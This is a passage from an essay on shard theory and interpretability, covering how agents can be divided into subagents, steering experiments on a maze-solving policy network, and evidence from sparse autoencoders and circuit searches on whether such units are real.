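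Lawrence Chan's summary of shard theory contrasts shards with subagents, partly because some shards are inactive most of the time. Kaj Sotala, who has written about the mind as a collection of subagents, replied that subagents can be like that too. He added that "subagent" may not be a concept that cuts reality at its joints, so whether a subagent is always active depends on where one draws its boundaries. For example, ten subagents that are each active for a different tenth of the day make up one larger subagent that is always active. Part of the contrast between the two theories may therefore come from different choices of boundaries.

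### Do agentic shards seize power?

Some claims in shard theory seem to require definite shards. One, in Chan's summary, is that agentic shards, which pursue a goal strategically, will gradually take control from reflex-like shards. For instance, a health-shard might steer someone away from a sweet shop. The sweets-shard then stays inactive and isn't reinforced, while the health-shard continues to be. If there is no fact about how many shards a person has, it is unclear what it would mean for one shard to take control from another.

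Chan illustrated the claim with a toy model in which each shard outputs a score and the agent follows one shard's advice at a time. The probability of following a particular shard comes from the softmax formula, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all the shards. Chan gave no figures, so suppose that the health-shard has a score of 2 and the sweets-shard a score of 1. The health-shard wins with probability

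e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73.

Someone else might count the sweets-shard as two, one for chocolate and one for toffee, and give each a score of 1. The health-shard then wins only 58 per cent of the time. With three sweets-shards, it wins 48 per cent of the time and no longer controls most decisions.

These new models describe a different agent, so they don't show that counting shards differently changes which one is in charge. If the health-shard prevails in about 730 of 1,000 observed decisions, we can reject the model that predicts about 580. To divide the sweets-shard without changing the agent, we have to choose scores for the parts so that their powers of e add up to the original 2.72. Two equal parts each need a score of 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31, which brings the health-shard's share back to 73 per cent.

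A shard's score therefore means nothing until we know which division it belongs to. On the real-pattern view, we can safely make a claim about shards only if we specify the division or the claim is true however we divide the person. "The health-shard beats a single sweets-shard 73 per cent of the time" meets the first condition, and "This person walks past the sweet shop 73 per cent of the time" meets the second.

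The claim about seizing power partly passes this test. In Chan's model, the agentic shard's score keeps rising while the others stay the same, so its probability of winning approaches 100 per cent against any fixed number of rivals. It reaches 99 per cent at a score of 5.6 against one rival with a score of 1, and at a score of 7.9 against ten such rivals. Miscounting the rivals would therefore change the predicted time of the takeover, but not the prediction that it will happen.

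The word "agentic" is harder to justify. The health-shard might consist of a habit of crossing the road before the sweet shop, a dislike of feeling sluggish and a vivid memory of the dentist. None of these can plan, so at this level no agentic shard has seized power, and some habits and feelings have grown stronger. We could test whether describing them together as an agent adds anything by seeing what happens when the person moves to a town where the only pavement runs past a sweet shop. If the parts work together to plan, the person will probably find a new way to avoid temptation, such as leaving their money at home, which a loose bundle of habits is less likely to produce. Chan wasn't sure of the mechanism either, and thought that shards might merge and reconcile instead of fighting for control.

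### Many ways to divide the same agent

There is now some mathematics for dividing agents in different ways. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. Its subagents are also probability distributions, so the theory meets Kulveit's requirement that wholes and parts be the same type of object. The probability that the whole agent gives to an outcome o is

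P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … ,

where P₁, P₂ and so on are the subagents, the βs are weights that add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. In Chan's model the agent follows one shard at a time, but here every subagent affects every choice. The formula suits networks whose last layer adds up contributions to each outcome's score before applying softmax, because adding scores has the effect of multiplying probabilities.

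Lee and colleagues prove that any agent of this kind can be divided into any number of distinct subagents. The table shows two divisions of an invented agent. The numbers are relative probabilities, so the whole agent is four times as likely to choose juice as milk. Each division has two equally weighted subagents. Multiplying their numbers for each drink, taking the square root and rescaling gives the whole agent's numbers.

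| | Juice | Milk | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agent | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Division A: very keen on juice | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Division A: indifferent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Division B: likes juice and milk equally | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Division B: likes juice and avoids milk | 16 | 1 | 4 |

Both divisions give the same agent, so nobody could tell from its choices among these drinks whether it contains a part that likes milk. Researchers would need evidence from inside the network, and there may be none, since the theorem doesn't require subagents to correspond to identifiable circuits. Lee and colleagues also prove a general version of the adjustment from 1 to 0.31. Replacing a subagent with several smaller ones leaves the whole agent unchanged if the smaller ones combine to give the original and their weights add up to its weight.

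Another of their theorems shows that a subagent can benefit from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. They measure how good an outcome is for a subagent by the logarithm of the probability that the subagent gives it. Suppose that the agent in the table joins another agent that prefers juice even more strongly. The pair will choose juice more often than the first agent would alone, so the first agent benefits. But that agent can also be divided into a part that prefers milk, with relative probabilities of 1, 4 and 1, and a part that strongly prefers juice, with 64, 1 and 4. Joining the pair makes the part that prefers milk worse off. The same problem complicates David Udell's hope that shards of human value might bargain on humanity's behalf, because a bargain that is good for a shard could be bad for one of its subshards.

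*A phylogeny of agents* argues that similar ambiguities affect judgements about whole AI systems. Its example is a fully automated company, which one could describe as a market, a system that predicts its inputs, or a single utility maximiser. The company could be aligned under one description and misaligned under another. Anyone assessing its safety would therefore have to say which description they are using.

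### Competition inside a network

Shards compete in Chan's model because of its softmax formula. *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* is Beren Millidge's best guess at what this competition could mean in an actual network. Millidge, who has a background in reinforcement learning and computational neuroscience, warns that the interpretation may misunderstand the theory. On this reading, shards are relatively independent subnetworks, each of which carries out a behaviour that earned reward in the past. A subnetwork becomes more active the more the current situation resembles those that led to reward. The subnetworks compete because their outputs pass through something like a softmax, where making one action more probable makes the others less so. Two shards could form a coalition if early parts of each also help to activate the other, and they might eventually merge.

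Millidge's reading could turn out to be false, which makes it more useful than a definition that fits any network. A network might instead do most of its sorting at the input, comparing the situation with past ones and then selecting a single action. It would then have no competing behaviours, though it might have "perceptual shards" that offer different interpretations of the situation. Or it might be a single circuit, in which every reward slightly changes the whole circuit and no part is separable.

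We also have to choose a threshold for loose coupling, just as we have to choose a smoothing width. But if the connections within each subnetwork were fifty times as strong as those between them, almost any reasonable threshold would pick out the same subnetworks. A realist could then fairly say that the division came from the network's structure rather than from our choice of threshold.

The evidence Millidge had in 2022 was mixed. In Inception V1, an image recognition network, features build on one another from curves to fur to dogs, and each tends to depend on many features in the layer below, which looks more like one big circuit. In language models, researchers had isolated circuits for specific jobs, such as identifying which person in a sentence is the indirect object, but they understood these models less well overall.

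Researchers have since developed ways to search for separable parts without deciding beforehand what the parts do. AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) discusses a method that splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original network. It is designed to find simple components and to use as few of them as possible for any one input. These two aims can conflict, so users have to decide how much weight to give each. Finding the same components across a wide range of weightings would be evidence for divisions in the network itself.

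However, Inception V1 and most language models of the time had learned mainly from labelled images or text, while shard theory is mainly about what rewards produce. When Millidge wrote, almost no one had studied what happens inside reasonably large networks trained by policy gradients.

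## The maze-solving network and shards identified by intervention

Within months of Millidge's remark, Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and a few others examined a network of the kind that almost no one had studied. The network moves a simulated mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. The team first described their experiments in a March 2023 forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) published a fuller account that October under the same title.

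Lauro Langosco and colleagues had already trained the network for a study of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image, and each detector produces a grid of activations called a channel. The network takes a picture of the whole maze as input and outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put.

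In training, the mouse started at the bottom left of randomly generated mazes, and the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. The only reward was 10, for reaching the cheese. By the end of training, the mouse reached it almost every time. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. In one maze it came within three squares of the cheese and went to the corner anyway. In another it stopped well short of both.

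The most informative mazes have a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner divide. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 of them, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A formula based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was closer to the top-right corner, fewer steps from the decision square, and closer to that square in a straight line.

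The last factor is odd, because a mouse that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly would care about the number of steps, not distances through walls. But the evidence for this factor is weaker than for the other two, and the formula is still right 81.7 per cent of the time without it.

The formula passes Dennett's test for a real pattern. Listing the outcomes of all 5,239 mazes takes about 4,520 bits if we know only the overall rate, and about 3,520 if we use the formula and mark its mistakes. This saves about 1,000 bits, far more than the 25 or so needed to state the formula's four fitted numbers. But it doesn't show that the network contains a cheese-shard and a corner-shard, because a single scale of value on which cheese counts for more when it is nearby could give the same predictions.

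### Changing the network from inside

Turner's first idea was to subtract the effect of cheese from the network's activations. The team ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, and recorded the 32,768 activations at a layer about halfway through. Subtracting the activations without cheese from those with cheese gave a "cheese vector". If the activations were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, for example, the cheese vector would be (1, 1). The team then subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every step the mouse took.

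In 100 mazes, this reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 81 to 3 per cent. The mouse usually went towards the top right instead. Adding random numbers of a similar size made its movements incoherent, so the cheese vector was not merely damaging the network.

But adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. Grietzer suggested that subtracting it hides the cheese at one location rather than weakening a general desire for cheese. If so, adding it would only signal cheese where the network has already detected some. The suggestion also implies that a vector from one maze should work in another if the cheese is in the same place. It does work, provided the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, subtracting the vector has the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, but in a few it doesn't.

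The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. The team looked through them and found eleven in which the high values moved when the cheese moved. In channel 55, the activation is normally about 0.6 where the cheese is and about −0.2 elsewhere.

To test whether these channels affect the mouse mainly through the cheese's location, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. This changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. They also measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, and compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random.

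| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location differed. But most of their effect remained when it was the same, and Turner thought the numbers were weaker than they should be if the channels carried only the cheese's location. The averages also include many squares where the cheese hardly affects the best move, which may be why the result at decision squares is clearer.

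In the best-known experiment, the team changed a single activation, setting one position in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked well for places near the path from the bottom left to the top right, but less well further from it. A member of the team guessed that, in the largest mazes, changing about eleven activations would send the mouse to the top left half the time and to the bottom right about 14 per cent of the time.

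Mini and colleagues also scored this method by the average probability per step (a geometric mean) that the mouse would walk straight to a chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the score was 0.647 when they changed only channel 55 and 0.695 when they changed all eleven channels. If every step had these probabilities, the mouse would be about twice as likely to take ten correct steps in a row in the second case (2.6 per cent) as in the first (1.3 per cent). Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of responding to cheese that the team had not found.

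The team made a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding it drew the mouse further into the corner, though subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. When they added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, each still had its usual effect. This is some of the best evidence that the two influences are at least partly separate.

### Turner's claim to have found shards

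In the comments on the forum post, Turner wrote that the team had looked for shards "and (I think) found them". He was referring to shard theory's claims that agents have multiple goals, each active in certain contexts; that past reinforcement events help to predict which will be active; and that each goal consists of subshards that can be changed separately. He gave channels 55 and 42 as an example of such subshards. Setting an activation in channel 55 can draw the mouse to many parts of a maze, while doing the same in channel 42 seems to work only in certain regions.

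A commenter asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation and not simply as its belief about where the cheese is. Grietzer replied that the different cheese-tracking channels seem to start different computations, each of which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the network's calculation draws the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese, a definition that includes channel 55. He added that any motivation must eventually break down into parts that don't look like motivations.

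Turner is right about that last point, but it does not settle where the cheese-shard begins. The baby's pouch detector raised the same problem. If the shard includes the cheese detector, changing channel 55 changes part of the shard. If it does not, the change gives an unaltered shard false information. Both descriptions predict that the mouse will go to the wrong place.

However, an engineer would draw different conclusions from them. To make the mouse care less about cheese, wherever the cheese is, the engineer needs a quantity that sets the strength of its interest. The cheese vector doesn't set that strength, because adding it doesn't increase the interest and each vector works for only one small area.

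The team's claim has another difficulty, which the discussion did not raise. Pope and Turner's definition groups computations by similar reinforcement events, but this network had only one kind of event, reaching cheese near the top-right corner, so the same rewards strengthened both going to cheese and going to the corner. By reinforcement history alone, the two tendencies could belong to one shard. The team separated them by when they are active and by the effects of changing them, which is reasonable but isn't quite the method in the definition. Because the team changed only the activations of a trained network, its experiments could not show which rewards had shaped which channel.

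### Causes without sharp boundaries

A realist might object that only a thing with definite boundaries can cause anything. If there is no fact about which units belong to the cheese-shard, no definite thing could push the mouse towards the cheese, and talk of the shard's influence is at best a figure of speech.

One reply draws on the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward has developed most fully. On this account, one variable causes another if intervening on the first would change the second, and would do so only through the first. A barometer's needle doesn't cause rain, even though the two go together, because moving the needle by hand doesn't bring rain. The relationship must also be reasonably stable, meaning it holds when other circumstances vary. A variable that meets these conditions counts as causally real, whatever it is made of.

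This account requires a quantity that can vary and a difference that follows when it changes. It does not require a sharp boundary. Mountains have vague edges, but they cause rain on the side that faces the wind, and reducing their height would reduce that rain.

The replacement experiment comes close to what interventionists ask for. The walls, the mouse and the cheese in the picture stay the same, and only the eleven channels change. The result also doesn't depend on exactly which cheese-tracking channels we include. The team redirected the mouse by changing one channel, a set of seven that they called "effective", or all eleven, though the number affected how well it worked.

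The realist could answer that in each experiment the researchers changed specific activations, so the activations caused the results and the shard had no effect of its own. Jaegwon Kim made a similar argument against the idea that mental states have effects beyond those of the brain. But the same reasoning would imply that activations have no effects of their own either, since they are fixed by electrical charges in a computer chip.

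When the researchers replaced all 2,816 activations in the eleven channels with those from a second maze that had its cheese in the same place, the most probable action stayed the same in 89 per cent of cases. The cheese location that the activations jointly represent is therefore a better guide to what the mouse will do than the full list of their values, most of which could have been different without affecting its choice.

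So the objection from causal power fails, but the interventionist criterion doesn't tell us how to divide a network into shards. Almost any part of the network has some effect on the mouse. Even the eleven randomly chosen channels changed the action probabilities slightly. Requiring stability excludes many of these parts, but stability comes in degrees. Setting an activation in channel 55 works in the upper part of most mazes and often fails in the lower part, and someone has to decide whether that is stable enough.

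### One shard, several channels or a single direction

There are at least three ways to describe the cheese-related part of the network: as one cheese-shard, as a collection of subshards that correspond to channels, or as a single direction, the cheese vector. The experiments are stronger evidence against some versions of these descriptions than against others.

Treating the eleven channels as a single cheese-shard is enough to predict roughly what the mouse will do at a fork, but not to control the mouse, because the channels don't all behave alike. Setting an activation in channel 88 has much the same effect as in channel 55, whereas channel 42 works differently. A researcher who grouped 55 with 42 and treated 88 as the exception would predict the effects of these changes less accurately than one who grouped 55 with 88. Both researchers would have the same purpose and could accept the same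 amount of error, so the first grouping is mistaken. However, the evidence comes from looking at examples, and the team published no figures for how much the three channels differ.

The number of subshards is much less certain. The team chose the eleven channels by eye, and someone stricter might have chosen nine. The seven "effective" channels do not include channel 42, although it is one of Turner's two examples of a subshard. Channels are also units of the network's design, and Langosco and colleagues fixed their number before training, so one subshard might extend over several channels or share a channel with another.

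A single direction is the weakest candidate for a cheese-seeking shard, because a different vector is needed for each area where the cheese might be. Such a vector is still useful for making the mouse ignore a particular piece of cheese.

A fourth division cuts across the other three. In July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* studied the same network's last convolutional layer. It compared two mazes that differed by one piece of wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other, and looked for the channels whose activations changed most. Many channels in this layer represented a direction, such as "go up" or "go right". In mazes like those in training, these channels indicate the way to the cheese, but when the cheese is far from the top right, they often indicate the way to the top right instead.

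The author then changed the values of channel 121, which stands for "go up", in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, up from 40 per cent. So channel 121 also affects behaviour, but it belongs to neither a cheese-shard nor a corner-shard, because it can push the mouse towards the cheese or the corner. As with Khalidi's lobster larva, we can group parts of this network by the goal they serve or by the movement they favour, and interventions support both groupings. The goal is easier to find halfway through the network, and the movement is easier to find near its end.

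The units researchers find also depend on which layers they examine. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on the same kind of maze. In the first layer, they found channels that responded to walls, paths and corners. At a later layer, some channels responded strongly near the mouse, but none responded only to the cheese. They suggested that the network might not pick out the cheese until a deeper layer, which would fit the team's discovery of channel 55.

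They also tested whether the tendency towards the corner is just a habit of moving up. In a maze without cheese, the network gave moving up a probability of more than 80 per cent. But in another maze, where the mouse could go up or take a path to the left that brought it closer to its goal, the network gave going left a probability of 96 per cent. Over a whole journey, the network therefore tends to head for a place, even though its last convolutional layer has channels for particular movements.

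### When is the cheese-shard active?

Shards are supposed to be active only in certain contexts. *Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024) tested this on Turner's network by removing the maze's walls. Without walls or cheese, the mouse headed for the top right only when it was near an edge or a corner, and showed no clear preference in the middle. The study then placed cheese in each corner and near the centre, and compared the mouse's preferred direction at every square with and without it. The cheese changed the preferred direction at nearby squares but made hardly any difference further away.

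The author expected the network's activations to show the same pattern. Early layers would register the cheese wherever it was, and at some later layer this information would disappear unless the mouse was close. The author then trained probes, which are simple formulas, to predict from a layer's activations whether the maze contained cheese. With enough activations, the probes were almost always right at nearly every layer, however far away the mouse was. Even at the layer that produces the action scores, they were right 90 per cent of the time.

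The size of the cheese's effect on the activations varied with its distance from the mouse. The cheese was placed in the bottom-left corner, and the mouse was moved away from it along the diagonal. The effect hardly changed in the early layers, but in the later ones it was large when the mouse was next to the cheese and had mostly faded about four squares away. It was strongest in the layer that follows the convolutional ones.

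Whether the cheese-shard is active therefore depends on which layers we include in it. If it includes the channels that respond to cheese, it is active whenever there is cheese in the maze. If it includes only the later layers, it is active only when the mouse is within about four squares of the cheese. Even then, the effect fades over several squares, so the exact cutoff depends on how small an effect we ignore.

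The study calls itself a starting point for further work, not conclusive evidence, and warns against generalising from one agent. A probe can show that a layer contains information, but not that the network uses it. The study did not change any of the later layers to see what would happen, but suggests this as a next step. Empty mazes are also very different from the narrow corridors the network was trained in, so some of the mouse's behaviour in them may just be confusion. But Mini and colleagues found that distance matters in ordinary mazes too.

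### Was the unit there before the researchers chose it?

In one respect, successful steering shows that researchers have discovered a part that was already there. Turner's team studied the network after it had been trained and did not train it further, so whatever made the mouse respond to a high value in channel 55 was already in the weights.

But steering forces a network into an unusual state, so it can show that a mechanism exists without showing that the network ordinarily uses it. The value of +5.5 is far above anything that cheese normally produces in channel 55, and the team chose it by trying different values on one maze. The replacement experiment is better evidence about ordinary behaviour, because the network itself produced the new activations. The combination was still unusual, since the other 117 channels came from a different maze.

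None of this shows that the eleven channels formed a unit before the researchers grouped them. Each channel was already connected to the mouse's behaviour, and channels 55 and 88 were already similar, but the researchers decided to stop at eleven. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of items that can be added up to approximate a network's activations, reduce the need to choose by eye, though using them also involves choices.

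A realist can say that the cheese-shard has a boundary and that the team found only part of the shard. Researchers could test this by adding components to the set they change, starting with the most effective, and measuring how well they can redirect the mouse each time. If success rose until it matched the effect of moving the real cheese, and then stopped abruptly, the stopping point would be a good candidate for a boundary in the network. If each component helped a little less than the one before, with no clear break, any cut-off would be the researchers' choice. The scores for one channel and for all eleven give only two points on this curve, too few to show its shape.

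Researchers could also study many agents instead of one, to see whether the same units account for agents with different histories. The maze task is still in use. For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt it with simpler mazes to compare training methods. In the most relevant recent study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young examine whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue in new situations, though they do not discuss shards.

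Brown and Young trained 298 agents to find objects in mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, and some agents were trained in two stages, first to pursue one object and then another. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never had to choose between. A single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to set the scores. Values from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

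They then built a model that predicts these choices from the training history alone. It represents each agent by ten hidden variables and simulates how rewards change them. Its other 57 numbers are the same for all agents. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two.

The central part of the model is a measure of how similar two objects seem to the agent. Suppose that sharing a shape counts three times as much as sharing a colour, and that training gives a red cross a value of 4. A blue cross then gets a value of 3 and a red ring a value of 1. An agent choosing between those two will go to the blue cross with probability e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88 per cent.

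This is close to the behaviour-based measure of similarity between reinforcement events that Pope and Turner's definition lacks. Brown and Young chose to describe objects by colour and shape, but the agents' choices determined how much each feature counts and which features the agents tend to confuse.

The hidden variables are much less definite than the similarities. Brown and Young found that eight variables worked as well as ten. Even with the number fixed, a rotation can mix the variables together without changing the predictions at all, provided another part of the model is changed to match. Brown and Young handle this by requiring part of the model to have a particular form, which selects one version from infinitely many. Treating each hidden variable as a shard would therefore mistake a convention for a discovery. The similarities stay the same under every rotation, so two researchers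 who disagreed about whether a red cross is more similar to a blue cross or to a red ring could find out which of them was right.

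## Dictionary items that split and trait directions that recur

Brown and Young used an agent's choices to infer which objects it sees as similar. Another approach is to compare how different rewards change the agent's parameters. In a short 2025 post, *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, Jacob Drori turned this idea into a definition that someone could program.

Drori interprets "contextually activated computations" as directions in parameter space. A direction specifies fixed proportions for changing many parameters, such as adding 3 to one weight for every 1 added to another. He then replaces reinforcement events with updates, the changes that a reinforcement learning algorithm makes to the parameters at each step. Two updates are similar if they fall into the same cluster. One update may fall into several clusters, and Drori suspects that updates combine by addition, so he proposes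 finding the clusters with a sparse autoencoder. This small network learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each update as a sum of a few of them. Each dictionary item is a shard, and its cluster consists of the updates whose sums include it.

Suppose an agent has three parameters. A typical juice reward changes them by (3, 1, 0) and a typical milk reward by (0, 1, 3). Training algorithms usually process rewards in batches, so one update might combine two juice rewards with one milk reward, which gives (6, 3, 3). An autoencoder trained on many such updates could learn one item for juice and another for milk, and represent this update as two parts juice and one part milk. The agent would then have a juice-shard and a milk-shard.

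Overlapping clusters also help with chains in which each event resembles only its neighbors. An event can share one item with the event before it and another with the event after it, so nobody has to choose between grouping the whole chain together and splitting it at an arbitrary point.

Drori calls his choices "somewhat-arbitrary". He wanted something he could code quickly, and he left people out because networks seemed simpler. One choice was to count a dictionary item as active when a training update uses it, but a shard is supposed to be active when the agent meets a certain situation. To connect the two, researchers would have to subtract an item's direction from the trained parameters and see in which situations the agent behaved differently.

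Drori's three obstacles all come from the size of updates. For the maze-solving network, each update is a list of 3.5 million numbers. At four bytes per number, storing 100,000 updates would take 1.4 terabytes. An autoencoder with 10,000 items would need about 70 billion numbers, 20,000 times as many as the network has. Even a well-trained autoencoder might fail to rebuild real updates from only about a hundred items each.

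Drori suggests studying only some of the parameters, or training the autoencoder alongside the agent so that it needs only the most recent updates. The L3D method could shrink the autoencoder by storing its directions in a compressed form. Drori hopes that the last obstacle won't arise, because other researchers have found that reinforcement learning changes few of a language model's parameters. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it leaves 70 to 95 per cent of weights unchanged, compared with 5 to 15 per cent when a model learns from example answers. That is encouraging, but 5 per cent of a model with 7 billion weights is still 350 million. Even if each of a thousand updates changed few weights, the updates could have almost nothing in common.

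Nobody appears to have tried Drori's proposal. The nearest work is *SAEPO* (2026), which uses a sparse autoencoder during reinforcement learning to help decide which parts of a language model's answers deserve credit. SAEPO trains the autoencoder on the model's activations beforehand and then keeps it fixed, so its dictionary describes what the model represents, not what rewards change. For now, any evidence about whether Drori's items would be natural units has to come from dictionaries of activations.

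### How finely a dictionary divides

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes a list of activations, x, and computes a strength for each dictionary item, setting most of the strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each item's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get an approximation, x̂. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λS,

where the first part is the squared error, S is a penalty that rises as more items become active, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest items.

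The researcher also chooses how many items the dictionary has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) show why this matters, using the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A six-item dictionary can have one item for each colour and each shape, so representing a blue square takes two active items. A nine-item dictionary can have one for each combination, so it takes only one. The penalty on active items therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though "blue square" adds no information to "blue" and "square".

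Description length instead favours the smaller dictionary if all nine combinations are equally common and each item is either on or off. Naming a colour and then a shape takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = 3.17 bits, the same as naming one of nine combinations (log₂ 9). The larger dictionary therefore doesn't shorten the description of each picture, and it has three more items to state. An item for blue squares could be worth adding if most squares were blue. Similarly, if a baby usually got juice and milk together at breakfast, an autoencoder might learn a breakfast item, and description length could help decide whether to keep it.

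Leask and colleagues tested real dictionaries in two ways. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 items, on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. In one test, they added items from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If the reconstruction error fell, the item supplied something the smaller dictionary had missed. If it rose, the item mostly repeated what was already there. Of the 1,536 items in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary therefore left some things out, as well as being coarser than the next.

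In the other test, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 items of a dictionary to see whether those items were made of simpler ones. The second autoencoder had 2,304 items and used about four to represent each original. An item for Albert Einstein broke down into items for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When they gave a language model descriptions of an item's parts, it picked the right item out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

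These results count against the hope that a large enough dictionary will end the regress of subshards. A larger dictionary revealed new items, but it also produced compounds. The evidence is weaker than the Einstein example suggests, because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the original items, so the parts may leave out some of "Einstein". Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, meaning units that are unique, complete and indivisible. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that best suits the task, as would someone who holds the real-pattern view of shards.

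### Same data, different dictionaries

An autoencoder starts training with random weights, generated from a number called a seed. If a network had one true list of items and autoencoders could find it, changing the seed should make no difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 items each on the same part of a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They matched the items across the two dictionaries into the most similar pairs and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Only 42 per cent of items were shared, and only 30 per cent were shared between dictionaries four times as large trained on the much bigger model Llama 3 8B.

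Training more autoencoders helped only a little. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the items in a dictionary appeared in none of the others. Some items without a counterpart still had clear meanings, such as one that activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So an item can be easy to interpret even if some good methods would miss it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

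A larger study is more encouraging for realists. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each dictionary item reappeared. About 52 per cent of items appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 per cent appeared in at most 5 per cent. Removing the stable items damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many of the unstable ones.

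Gerasimov and colleagues also ran a "dead-salmon control", named after the notorious brain scan of a dead salmon. They trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few dictionary items recurred across seeds, although automatic explanations of the items could still score well. The items that recur in the trained model therefore reflect something it learned and aren't just a product of the method.

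Even the unstable items lie in roughly the same subspace in every dictionary. A subspace is like a flat map inside a larger space. One person could describe positions on the map using north and east as axes, and another could use north-east and north-west. Training with different seeds seems to produce different axes for the same subspace.

Dictionaries can disagree even when there is a fact about which axes are right, because the method can be too weak to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial data generated from 100 known items, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders reliably recovered the other 80. They also found the plane, but not the 20 items in it. If a set of dictionaries all placed the juice-shard and the milk-shard in the same plane but gave them different directions, a realist could still say that one pair of directions was correct. The realist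 would need other evidence to identify it, such as situations in which only one of the two shards was active.

### Eighty-five circuits for one task

If autoencoders are the source of the trouble, a direct search of the network should find a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

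A search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, there were on average about 536 ways to interpret its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithms to the network. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where changing the activations had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The interventionist criterion supported some groupings of channels in the maze-solving network over others, but it could not distinguish between these two algorithms.

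Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A network that performs many tasks has less freedom in how it performs each one, so an agent with a rich history of rewards may have fewer equally good explanations than these networks do. However, these networks are too simple to support a prediction of how many.

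Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the standard of success fixed, so the surviving explanations don't differ merely because they answer different questions. This is awkward for realists, who expect one answer, but it helps conventionalists less than it seems to. The XOR network contains 10,647 possible circuits in which every unit lies on a path from an input to the output. Only 85 of them, fewer than 1 per cent, compute XOR perfectly, and anyone who proposes one of the others is wrong.

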